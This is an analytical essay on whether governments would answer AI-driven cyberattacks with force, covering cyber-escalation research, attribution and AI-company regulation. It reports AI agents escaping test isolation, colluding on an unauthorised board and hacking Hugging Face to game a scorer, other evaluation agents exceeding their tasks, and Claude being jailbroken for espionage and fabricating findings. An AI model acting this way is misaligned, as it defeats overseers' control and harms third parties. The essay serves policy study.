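# Would governments use force over AI-driven cyber disruption, and would they act against AI companies?

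## What AI-driven cyber disruption is, and what a forcible response could be

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, spy on or damage computer systems without permission. Banks, hospitals, power grids and government offices run on software, and any sizable program has flaws that an intruder can use. For decades a shortage of skill gave some protection, because few people could find a serious flaw and turn it into a working break-in, and many of the best worked for states. Since 2025 AI models have been able to do much of that work. "AI-driven cyber disruption" means damage to computer systems, or to services that depend on them, in which an AI system did much of the attacking.

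Governments have long dealt with hackers, but AI gives them another party to act against: the frontier developers, a handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies have offices, staff and data centres that a government can find. A government that suffers a serious attack could strike back at whoever launched it. It could also restrict, take over or sabotage the company whose model was used in the attack. How likely any of this is depends heavily on the kind of attack and the kind of response, and much of the disagreement comes from leaving both vague.

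### Three events from 2025 and 2026

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the group worked for the Chinese state. It targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The operators chose the targets, told Claude that they worked for security firms running defensive tests, and split each operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

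Claude then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. People made a few of the decisions, such as whether to move from studying a network to breaking into it. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

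The harm was modest for such an ambitious operation. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, and the victims lost information. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* reports that some outside researchers doubted the campaign's effectiveness for this reason. The article's more lasting point is that the campaign ended because Anthropic could see what the group was doing on its servers and ban the accounts. Nobody could have done that if the group had used an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

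The second event came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the general public because it could find and exploit flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks of testing the model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found nearly all of the flaws, and worked out how to exploit many of them, without human guidance.

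Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model so that they could repair their systems first. It gave the same access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that the head start would last 6 to 12 months, because it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within that time, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

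The Mythos Preview episode matters here because a private company decided, more or less alone, who would hold a capability that intelligence agencies would once have guarded. Nobody used the model to attack anyone in this episode. In April, Gordon Goldstein concluded in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that only the AI industry, not the government, could contain the risk. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which suggests that Goldstein had underrated what a government can do to a company on its own territory.

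The third event happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran the models as agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, and it had switched off the safeguards that its public products have. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got round both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets.

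Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, copied four private code repositories and reached a limited amount of internal data, according to OpenAI's August technical report. No person had told them to. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they were looking for a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the effort was pointless, because the check the agents were trying to get past did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. The company called the incident a "warning shot".

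Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it reported the intrusion to the police. The damage was small, but a monitoring tool at OpenAI had flagged odd activity from the same evaluation on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. METR's findings warrant some caution because three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, gave much of the reading to AI tools that they themselves call unreliable, and did not try to verify OpenAI's own report. The main facts do not rest on METR alone, however, since Hugging Face published its account before it knew who the attacker was.

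Restricting access to such models could also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from intruders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face, an American company, less able to defend itself against an attacker that was also American.

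### How capable attacking models are in late 2026

All three events are already out of date as a guide to what models can do. The best public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models on simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these tests, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network named "The Last Ones". It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

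The institute then built harder networks. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July break-in, failed every time. The models on sale five months after the attack on Hugging Face are therefore much better at taking over networks than the ones that carried it out.

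Attacking in this way is also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. The conditions were favourable, because the institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team is the most serious of these limits, since a real bank or grid operator employs people to notice intruders. Safeguards would offer less protection than it might seem, because they restrain a company's customers but would not restrain a state that had stolen the model. They also did not restrain OpenAI's test agents in July, because OpenAI had removed the safeguards.

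The speed of progress is harder to pin down. The institute tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

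Open-weight models are behind, but not by enough to ignore. NIST, the US government's standards institute, tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", and it completed the attack in one of ten tries. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. A government cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

These results would lead one to expect a wave of attacks, but it has not yet arrived. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in November of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Yet Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, also noted that experts had not seen exploitation rise in step with the flood of newly found flaws. Defenders have been using the same models to fix flaws, which may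 be one reason. Attackers may also need time to change their habits, and some intrusions may have gone unnoticed. Because a large AI-driven attack would exceed the incidents described here, any forecast of how governments would respond to one has to rely on smaller cases and on older attacks that humans carried out.

### Four sources of disruption

Victims first ask who caused the disruption, and the answer affects nearly all of a government's options. There are four broad possibilities.

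Defence ministries plan for attacks by hostile states. The 2025 campaign through Claude falls into this category, although it was espionage, which states constantly practise on each other, and it shut nothing down. There may have been more such campaigns since. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions that suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. This is a second-hand remark from a consultancy that works in cyber defence, and it deserves little weight by itself. When the attacker is a state, the victim knows where to direct a protest or a military strike, but it also knows that the attacker can strike back.

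Criminals want money and tend to pick organisations that cannot defend themselves. Just Security names local hospitals and schools as typical victims, and argues that any resourceful group, including Russian criminals and North Korean cryptocurrency thieves, could copy the 2025 campaign. The larger fear is of attacks on infrastructure. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher whom Goldstein interviewed, said that models like Mythos make it "much easier for non-state actors to take down critical infrastructure", because power plants and water systems often run on software that nobody has updated for years. Arrests and sanctions, the usual tools against criminals, work badly when the criminals live in a country that will not hand them over. The victim's government then has to decide how far to hold that country responsible.

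A company's own agents can also do the damage, without anyone's permission. This was mainly hypothetical before July 2026, but reports of it have since become almost routine. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Criminal law fits these cases poorly. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the offence lies in knowingly hacking a website, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face at all. The developer can, however, turn the agents off once it notices them.

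The last possibility is a government operation that spreads beyond its target. This happened without AI in 2017, when NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine, crippled companies around the world. An AI-run operation could also go beyond its target because the agents choose some of their own steps.

The nearest documented case involves Britain's AI Security Institute, which also publishes the capability tests. During a cyber evaluation, it gave agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs they used it against real people and systems outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work in the autumn. The models came from Anthropic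 and OpenAI, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). The agents were being tested, not used as a weapon, but the case shows that a government can be the careless party. The authority that would normally lead the response would then also have to explain its own conduct.

An incident can fall under more than one heading. In the 2025 campaign, a Chinese attacker used an American company's model, so the victims' governments could blame China for the intrusion, but the American company's product had made it possible.

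### Sorting the responses

"Forcible response" here means any response that compels someone rather than asking, from a court order to an air strike. These responses differ in whom they target, who carries them out, and how severe they are.

A government can respond against either the attacker or the developer of the AI model. The responding government is either the developer's home government, which has legal authority over the developer, or a foreign one. Responses range in severity from requests, which are not forcible, through binding orders and custody of the model, to cyber operations and military strikes. Custody means the government takes control of the trained model and decides who may run it.

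| Severity | Against the attacker | Against the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A protest, or a demand that another state rein in its hackers | An appeal to delay a release or close accounts |
| Binding order | Arrest warrants, sanctions | An order to suspend access to a model |
| Custody of the model | Seizure of the machines on which the attacker runs it | Government control of the model and of who may use it |
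| Cyber operation | Disabling the attacker's servers | Sabotage of training or of data centres |
| Military strike | An attack on the unit responsible or its facilities | An attack on a data centre |

The options depend on which government is acting, more than the table can show. A home government can use every rung but seldom has reason to go beyond the third, because it can compel the company by law. A foreign government can make requests and set rules for what the company sells within its borders, but it cannot order the company to shut down a model everywhere or take custody of it. If its requests fail and the danger continues, its remaining options are sabotage or a strike on another state's territory. Foreign governments therefore lack the milder forcible measures, even though distrust is likely to be greatest in their case.

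The Hugging Face break-in shows that whether a government would respond forcibly depends on whether it knows who was responsible and on what counts as force. When the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know who was behind it or which model had been used, so a government that wanted to retaliate that day had no known target. Five days later, OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own. If a binding order to halt the tests counts as force, it is easy to imagine the US government issuing one, since OpenAI and the victim are both American and no foreign army would object. A military strike is plainly not something it would consider, because the target would be an American data centre whose owner could switch off the machines.

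If the same agents had shut down hospitals in another country, that country's government would have no power to order OpenAI to stop them. It could press Washington to act, or restrict OpenAI's business within its own borders. A cyber operation against the servers would be an intrusion into the United States, even if all of OpenAI's engineers agreed that the agents had to be stopped.

Or suppose that a foreign military unit had shut down those hospitals with an open-weight model. An order to the developer would achieve nothing, since the unit has its own copy. The main forcible options would be sanctions, a cyber operation against the unit and, if enough patients had died, perhaps a military strike. Someone who predicts that governments would act forcibly within days, meaning orders to domestic companies, does not really disagree with someone who expects almost no force, meaning missiles.

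## The view that cyberattacks seldom lead to military force

Political scientists who hold this view argue that a cyberattack very rarely leads the victim to send aircraft or troops, and they base this on more than twenty years of attacks that did not. They take for granted that governments will respond in other ways, by sanctioning, prosecuting and hacking their attackers.

Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen have counted cyber operations between rival states and studied how the victims responded. Erica and Shawn Lonergan have studied why such operations are poor tools for escalation, most fully in their book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023). Less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the four published *Putin's invasion of Ukraine didn't rely on cyberwarfare. Here's why* (March 2022). They were not surprised that the devastating digital first strike many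 analysts had predicted never came.

Erica Lonergan (2022) makes the claim most bluntly in *The Cyber Escalation Fallacy*, writing that of the hundreds of cyber incidents between hostile states, "none has ever triggered an escalation to war". One of her examples is Korea, where war is easy to imagine. North Korea carried out at least four major cyberattacks on the South, including one in 2013 that disrupted banks and broadcasters. Each time, the South Korean government did little more than blame the North or hint that it was responsible.

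### Counting cyber operations

The most quoted figure comes from *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), which Valeriano and Jensen wrote for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that generally opposes military intervention. They counted 272 documented operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. An operation here means a whole campaign by one state against a politically significant target in a rival state, and it may include thousands of separate intrusions. They classed only about one in seven operations as degradation, which damages or destroys part of the target's systems. The rest were espionage or disruption, meaning cheap harassment such as flooding a website with traffic.

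Only 11 of the 272 operations, or 4 per cent, produced even a temporary political concession. In all 11, the attacking state also used other means, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats, so hacking alone may have achieved nothing. This may make military force less likely, because a state that gains little from hacking a rival has little reason to escalate its attacks, and its victim has less to lose by waiting.

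The victims' replies were mild too, and rarely more severe than the original attack. In 89 cases, about a third, the victim retaliated by cyber means within a year, and 54 of those replies were minor, such as defacing a website. Most of the others were American counterattacks on persistent Russian and Chinese hackers.

The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* introduced an expanded version of the dataset, with 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. The share of incidents that won a concession fell to 2.8 per cent. Espionage made up 61 per cent of the incidents. The researchers also scored severity from one (probing a network) to ten (mass death as a direct result of the attack), and no incident scored above six.

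The one-in-three figure covers only cyber replies, so it doesn't measure how often victims used their armed forces. On that question, the case for restraint rests on the observation that nobody can name a war that a cyberattack started. The dataset is also limited to known operations by states, so it would not include an attack by a ransomware gang or by a company's own runaway agents. Valeriano and Maness (2018), in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, admit that researchers cannot count attacks that nobody noticed, and that criminal attacks would need different methods. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, a European project with broader rules for inclusion, lists 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024, which gives some idea of how much a count of rival states leaves out.

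### Why victims hold back

The simplest explanation is that most of the damage from cyberattacks can be undone. Lonergan and colleagues point out that when Russian hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine in the winter of 2015, the power came back within hours and nobody died. Even Stuxnet, the sabotage program that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, did less damage than a small missile strike would have. Governments find it hard to justify killing people over an interruption that has already ended. Johansmeyer (2026) reaches a similar view in *Small and Unthreatening*, finding that the financial losses from three famous malware outbreaks were more limited and reversible than people feared.

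In 2022 Erica Lonergan knew of only one death connected with a cyberattack, that of a German patient whose treatment was interrupted when ransomware hit a hospital. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests, had contributed to another patient's death in 2024. Britain handled that attack as a crime. Governments might respond differently to a hundred deaths in one night than to one death that investigators link to an attack a year later.

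Attribution also takes time. The United States and Britain did not publicly blame Russia for NotPetya until almost eight months after it struck, and by then most victims had rebuilt their systems. Some attackers deliberately prolong the delay. In 2019 and 2020, according to Erica Lonergan, a group linked to the Chinese government posed as Iranian while it hacked Israeli targets. A slow investigation gives people time to calm down and officials time to prepare sanctions or criminal charges. This is probably the weakest part of the case, because Valeriano and Maness themselves think that people exaggerate the difficulty of attribution, and a frightened government might act on a guess rather than wait.

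Secrecy also helps keep cyberattacks from leading to military force. Leaders are under less pressure to look strong when they have not told the public about an attack, and attackers who have not admitted to it can stop without losing face. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, experts feared that Iran would attack Americans in the Middle East. Instead, Iranian hackers began probing American networks within a day, which let Iran show its displeasure in a way that Washington could ignore.

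AI companies have made this kind of silence harder to keep. Anthropic in 2025 and Hugging Face in 2026 each decided for itself when to tell the public about an attack. Secrecy is also of little use when people can see the effects, such as when petrol stations run out of fuel.

Another reason is that a cyberattack lets a government retaliate without killing anyone. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump ordered air strikes, then called them off, citing the likely casualties. Instead, the United States reportedly hacked Iranian computer systems used in attacks on oil tankers. Russia may have made a similar choice after Turkey shot down one of its military jets in 2015, since a wave of cyberattacks then hit Turkish banks and government websites. Valeriano and Jensen call such operations a release valve, and survey experiments and wargames have given their view some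 support.

The Iranian case is less reassuring given what happened next. About six months later, after a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq, the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and Iran fired missiles at American bases. The cyber operation may have helped avoid a war in June, but it did not resolve the dispute. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns against expecting such operations to calm crises in general. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, accept that cyber operations relieve pressure in peacetime but argue that they become destabilising in an acute crisis.

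The last mechanism is the practical difficulty of cyber operations. To switch off a rival's air defences, a state needs a way into that particular system, and Lonergan and colleagues write that preparing such a complex operation takes years. Using the access may also reveal it, so spies who are learning a lot from a network have good reason to leave it undamaged. This makes it hard for two states to escalate cyberattacks against each other over a few days. A government that wants to do serious damage at short notice will find artillery easier to use, but in most disputes governments don't want to go that far.

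AI affects this mechanism more than the others. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the AI Security Institute's hardest test network in hours. That network had no defenders, and taking over office computers is easier than damaging a power station. But if preparation time shrinks from years to days, a state in a crisis will have cyber options it would have lacked before.

### What governments did after four large attacks

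The NotPetya attack is the best single piece of evidence for restraint, because a state caused enormous damage and no government responded with military force. Russian military hackers released the malware in Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread to shipping, energy and pharmaceutical companies around the world, including companies from several NATO members. It caused more than $10 billion in damage. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military in February 2018. The United States imposed sanctions that March and charged six Russian intelligence officers in October 2020.

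Still, some features of NotPetya made restraint easier. It targeted Ukraine, so the harm elsewhere looked reckless rather than deliberate. Nobody is known to have died, and Russia has nuclear weapons.

In May 2021 a criminal ransomware gang named DarkSide broke into Colonial Pipeline's computers, and the company shut down a pipeline that carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The pipeline stayed shut for about five days, and drivers queued for petrol. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility because the gang was in Russia. The Justice Department recovered a large part of the ransom. In June Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that Russia should treat as off limits.

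Two of the American responses were forcible in the broader sense. Within weeks, the government issued binding security rules to pipeline companies, so it first compelled potential victims at home rather than the attackers. Later in 2021, US Cyber Command worked with a partner government to disrupt REvil, another ransomware gang with links to Russia. Erica Lonergan cites the REvil operation as evidence that the United States can use its cyber forces without starting a wider conflict.

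Albania came closer to invoking a military alliance after Iranian hackers knocked out many of its government's online services in July 2022, apparently because the country hosts the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The government considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but decided against it. In September it broke off relations with Iran and expelled the embassy's staff, and the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. This was an unusually harsh diplomatic response to a cyberattack, but it did not stop the hackers, who hit Albania's border police systems within days.

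The Viasat case is harder to interpret. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used the American company's satellite network. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. In May the European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia. Erica Lonergan judged that the effects were temporary and made no meaningful difference to the Ukrainian military's communications. Western governments were already punishing Russia for the invasion with sanctions and arms for Ukraine, so nobody can tell what they would have done about Viasat alone. Still, the attack spilled over into NATO countries at the start of a major war nearby, and it did not bring the alliance into the fighting.

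### Israel's strike on Hamas hackers

On 5 May 2019 the Israeli military announced that it had stopped a cyberattack by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, and had then bombed the building where the hackers worked. This is the best-known case of a government responding to a cyberattack with an air strike, and people who worry about escalation often cite it.

By Israel's own account, the cyberattack had already failed, so harm cannot explain the strike. The case was unusual because Israel and Hamas were in the middle of a weekend of heavy fighting, in which militants in Gaza fired hundreds of rockets and Israel bombed hundreds of targets. Bombing one more building added little to the risk of escalation, and Hamas had no air force or nuclear weapons to escalate with. Israel treated the hackers as enemy fighters in an existing conflict. The United States had done something similar in August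 2015, when it killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker and recruiter for Islamic State, in a drone strike in Syria.

The case therefore refutes the claim that governments never bomb hackers, but it is poor evidence that a cyberattack can start a war. It also suggests that the risk of a military response would be highest for an armed group that used an open-weight model to attack a much stronger state, especially one already fighting it. Such a group's position would be more like Hamas's than Russia's.

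### Whether the record applies to AI

None of the incidents in the dataset caused mass death or sustained damage to a whole country, so the record may show only how states respond to limited harm. If none of the 433 incidents led to a war, a rough statistical rule (three divided by the number of cases) puts the chance of war from another incident of the same kind below about 0.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The rule gives no limit for incidents of severity seven or more, because there are no past cases.

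Even a rate of 0.7 per cent is less reassuring if AI makes attacks much more common. At that rate, a hundred more incidents would carry about an even chance of at least one war. This calculation treats incidents as independent, which they are not. The true rate is presumably far lower than 0.7 per cent, but 433 cases are too few to show that.

The researchers' explanations also depend on the harm staying small. Valeriano and Jensen argue that states have held back mainly because aggressive tactics do not work. If AI makes those tactics work, their theory would imply less restraint from attackers. They also feared in 2019 that a more aggressive American policy, under which the military hacks foreign networks before an attack arrives, would break the pattern of restraint. Three years later, Erica Lonergan wrote that the feared escalation had not happened. She did not rule it out, and she added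 that an attack might temporarily paralyse a whole sector of an economy.

*Statement of Brandon Valeriano, PhD*, written for a Senate committee in 2017, avoids the phrase "cyber war" on the grounds that war requires violence and death, and there had been none in cyberspace. The lack of deaths was a good reason to doubt predictions of cyber war in 2017, but it is no reason to expect restraint after an attack that does kill people.

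The best reply is that AI-driven attacks may stay limited because defenders have the same tools. Besides the flaws that Project Glasswing's partners have found, an OpenAI model found 948 in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and wrote patches that a human researcher reviewed, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Each of the 948 could have let an intruder with limited access take fuller control of a machine. Defenders may also have an advantage against physical damage. A brief from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that sabotaging machinery often costs an attacker more than preventing it costs the defender.

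Several experienced practitioners share this optimism, at least about the worst cases. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Matt Tait, a former specialist at Britain's signals intelligence agency, who sees no chance of Anthropic's best models copying themselves onto ordinary computers, because the models need machines that exist only in data centres. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break in, stay in place or escape the police.

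These are good objections to the idea of an unstoppable rogue AI, but they apply less to a state that runs its own model in its own data centre, or a gang that rents computers to run an open-weight one. Defences will also improve unevenly, because a large technology company can repair a flaw within days and a small hospital or water company often cannot. The average attack may stay minor while a few places remain where an attack could kill. Those places matter more here than the average, because force would most likely follow a rare, severe attack.

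The only recent forecast that addresses part of this question came from the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Its 2025 edition predicted that a deepfake or an attack by AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations within a year. Such a debate is far short of force, but governments would probably hold one before using force together. The State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* later set out the conditions. The prediction would come true if the UN Security Council held an urgent session in response to a specific attack, or if NATO members consulted under Article 4, which any member can invoke if it feels threatened. A scheduled debate would not count.

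*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) was published on 8 October, and *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) grades the forecast "Partial" because AI risks had reached the Security Council on 23 September, but the graders had not established that any attack had triggered an emergency debate. By the report's own earlier test, the forecast failed. This supports the case for restraint only weakly, because the AI-driven attacks of that year did so little damage that governments had no strong reason to call an emergency session.

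## The view that an AI-driven attack could start a war by mistake

Past restraint depended partly on victims eventually finding out who had attacked them. Robert Wright, an American journalist and author, worries that a government could blame the wrong party for an attack and act on that mistake.

### Wright's scenario and Joshi's reply

In July 2026, days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Wright described in NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* how a similar attack could lead to a third world war. He based the scenario on two newspaper reports. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, told the Washington Post that the break-in would have counted as cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese. The Wall Street Journal reported that Hugging Face had not known who was responsible.

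In Wright's scenario, a non-state group gets hold of a capable hacking agent, perhaps by jailbreaking Anthropic's Fable 5, and blacks out part of the American power grid. A few influential Americans hostile to China then blame China for the attack, citing circumstantial evidence from an analyst at an ideological think tank. An unwise president decides that only retaliation in kind will stop the attacks, and the United States starts blacking out Chinese power grids. China retaliates, and the conflict escalates to missiles and bombs, possibly nuclear ones. Wright does not expect this within the next year or two, but he argues that a war between nuclear powers would be so destructive that even a small chance of one justifies a serious effort to reduce that risk.

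Shashank Joshi, the Washington bureau chief of The Economist and formerly its defence editor, disagreed. He thought the United States was unlikely to blame China for a non-state attack on critical infrastructure, and that even if it did, the evidence suggests retaliation tends to stay limited rather than escalate. Another person, whom Wright describes only as well known in AI policy, replied privately that if the grid went out and the culprit might be either China or a rogue AI, "we wouldn't jump to a conclusion".

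Wright answered that both replies assume careful leaders. They require a president who appoints capable, honest intelligence officials and listens to them instead of to a favourite broadcaster. He thought President Trump did neither, and cited a report in which a senior official described Trump as in "revenge mode" while bombing Iran for 11 straight days. Wright had a similar worry about China. He thought Xi Jinping may sometimes have to satisfy an angry public, though Americans tend to imagine that Xi can pursue the national interest calmly.

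Wright's answer is more convincing as a general point about leaders than as a prediction about Trump and China, because Trump has since been friendly to Xi. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two holding hands and briefly hugging in November. Trump, who talks of a "very special relationship" with Xi, may well be slow to blame China for a blackout, though this could change quickly.

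### Putting numbers on the dispute

Wright's scenario requires four steps to happen in order, so its probability is the product of four probabilities, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and the values below only illustrate how the disagreement works.

| Step | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|
| In a given year, a non-state group causes major disruption in the United States | 0.1 | 0.1 |
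| The US government blames China | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The president retaliates in kind | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The exchange turns military | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Yearly risk of war** | **1 in 5,000** | **1 in 625** |

Doubling the last three values raises the ten-year risk eightfold, from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 63. Two people who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore reach very different views about whether governments should worry.

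Neither of Wright's critics disputes the first step, since both discuss what would happen after a blackout. Both dispute the blame, but only Joshi addresses the two remaining steps, with his point about limited retaliation. Wright's answer about careless leaders is a reason to raise the values for blame and retaliation. He also suspects that people underestimate the final step because they expect Xi to stay calmer than he would.

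Multiplying averages like this can also understate the risk, because a president who blames China on thin evidence is probably more likely to hit back hard. Suppose that half of all presidents are careful and half are rash, and that the rash ones are three times as likely to take the dangerous course at each of the last three steps. If the averages stay at the lower values, the yearly risk rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 2,900, and 96 per cent of it comes from the rash presidents. So the danger could be worth planning for, as Wright argues, even if Joshi is right about how most American governments would behave.

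The evidence Joshi cites is also stronger for some steps than for others. Counts of past cyber operations show that states usually reply mildly or not at all, which is a good reason to think that a president would not black out Chinese cities. The counts are much less useful for predicting how China would respond if a president did, because no state has yet blacked out the cities of a nuclear-armed rival.

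### What AI changes at each step

AI most clearly affects the first step. Blacking out part of a country used to require the patience and skill of a state's hackers. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a hypothetical day in 2030 when power, banking, phones and flights fail together and the government cannot tell who is responsible or why. According to the paper, terrorist groups and individuals, as well as states, may become able to attack on this scale. If AI doubled the annual chance of such an attack from 0.1 to 0.2, the overall risk of war by mistake would also double, even if leaders behaved no worse than before.

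When more attackers are capable, investigators also have more suspects, which makes it harder to assign blame. They identify hackers largely by their habits, such as the tools a group prefers, the servers it rents and the hours it works. Groups have copied each other before, as when Chinese hackers posed as Iranian, but maintaining a disguise through a long operation takes discipline. An AI model could use published reports about another group to reproduce its habits at every stage. This is an inference from what the models can do, not from a known case.

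An attacker's choice of model can mislead investigators too. A criminal gang in any country could use a Chinese open-weight model such as Kimi K3, so traces of it in an American power company's computers would be almost no evidence that the Chinese government was involved. The think-tank analyst in Wright's scenario would probably cite the traces anyway.

The victim often would not know that an AI had carried out the attack. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening*, published in February 2026 by CNAS, another Washington think tank, warned that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities or ordinary methods. CNAS expects most AI-enabled attacks to be far less visible than the 2025 campaign, which ran on Anthropic's own service.

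Agents that escape from a test create a different kind of confusion, because they cause intrusions that nobody intended. The victims have included a government as well as a private company, Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. Australia is an American ally, so there was little danger of a crisis. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, officials in Beijing would have found an intruder from an American company and would have had good reason to doubt that the intrusion was unintended.

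AI can also make attribution easier. It can help investigators analyse an intrusion, and a company whose servers ran the attacking agents can search its own records. OpenAI identified its agents within days of Hugging Face's disclosure, whereas governments took months to blame Russia for NotPetya. Company records don't help when an attacker runs an open-weight model on its own machines, and otherwise they help only if the company admits its agents were involved.

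The best recent evidence about mistaken blame comes from a case that did not involve hacking. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an analyst using AI misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and an intelligence report described it as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. American forces came close to boarding the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story comes from four anonymous sources.

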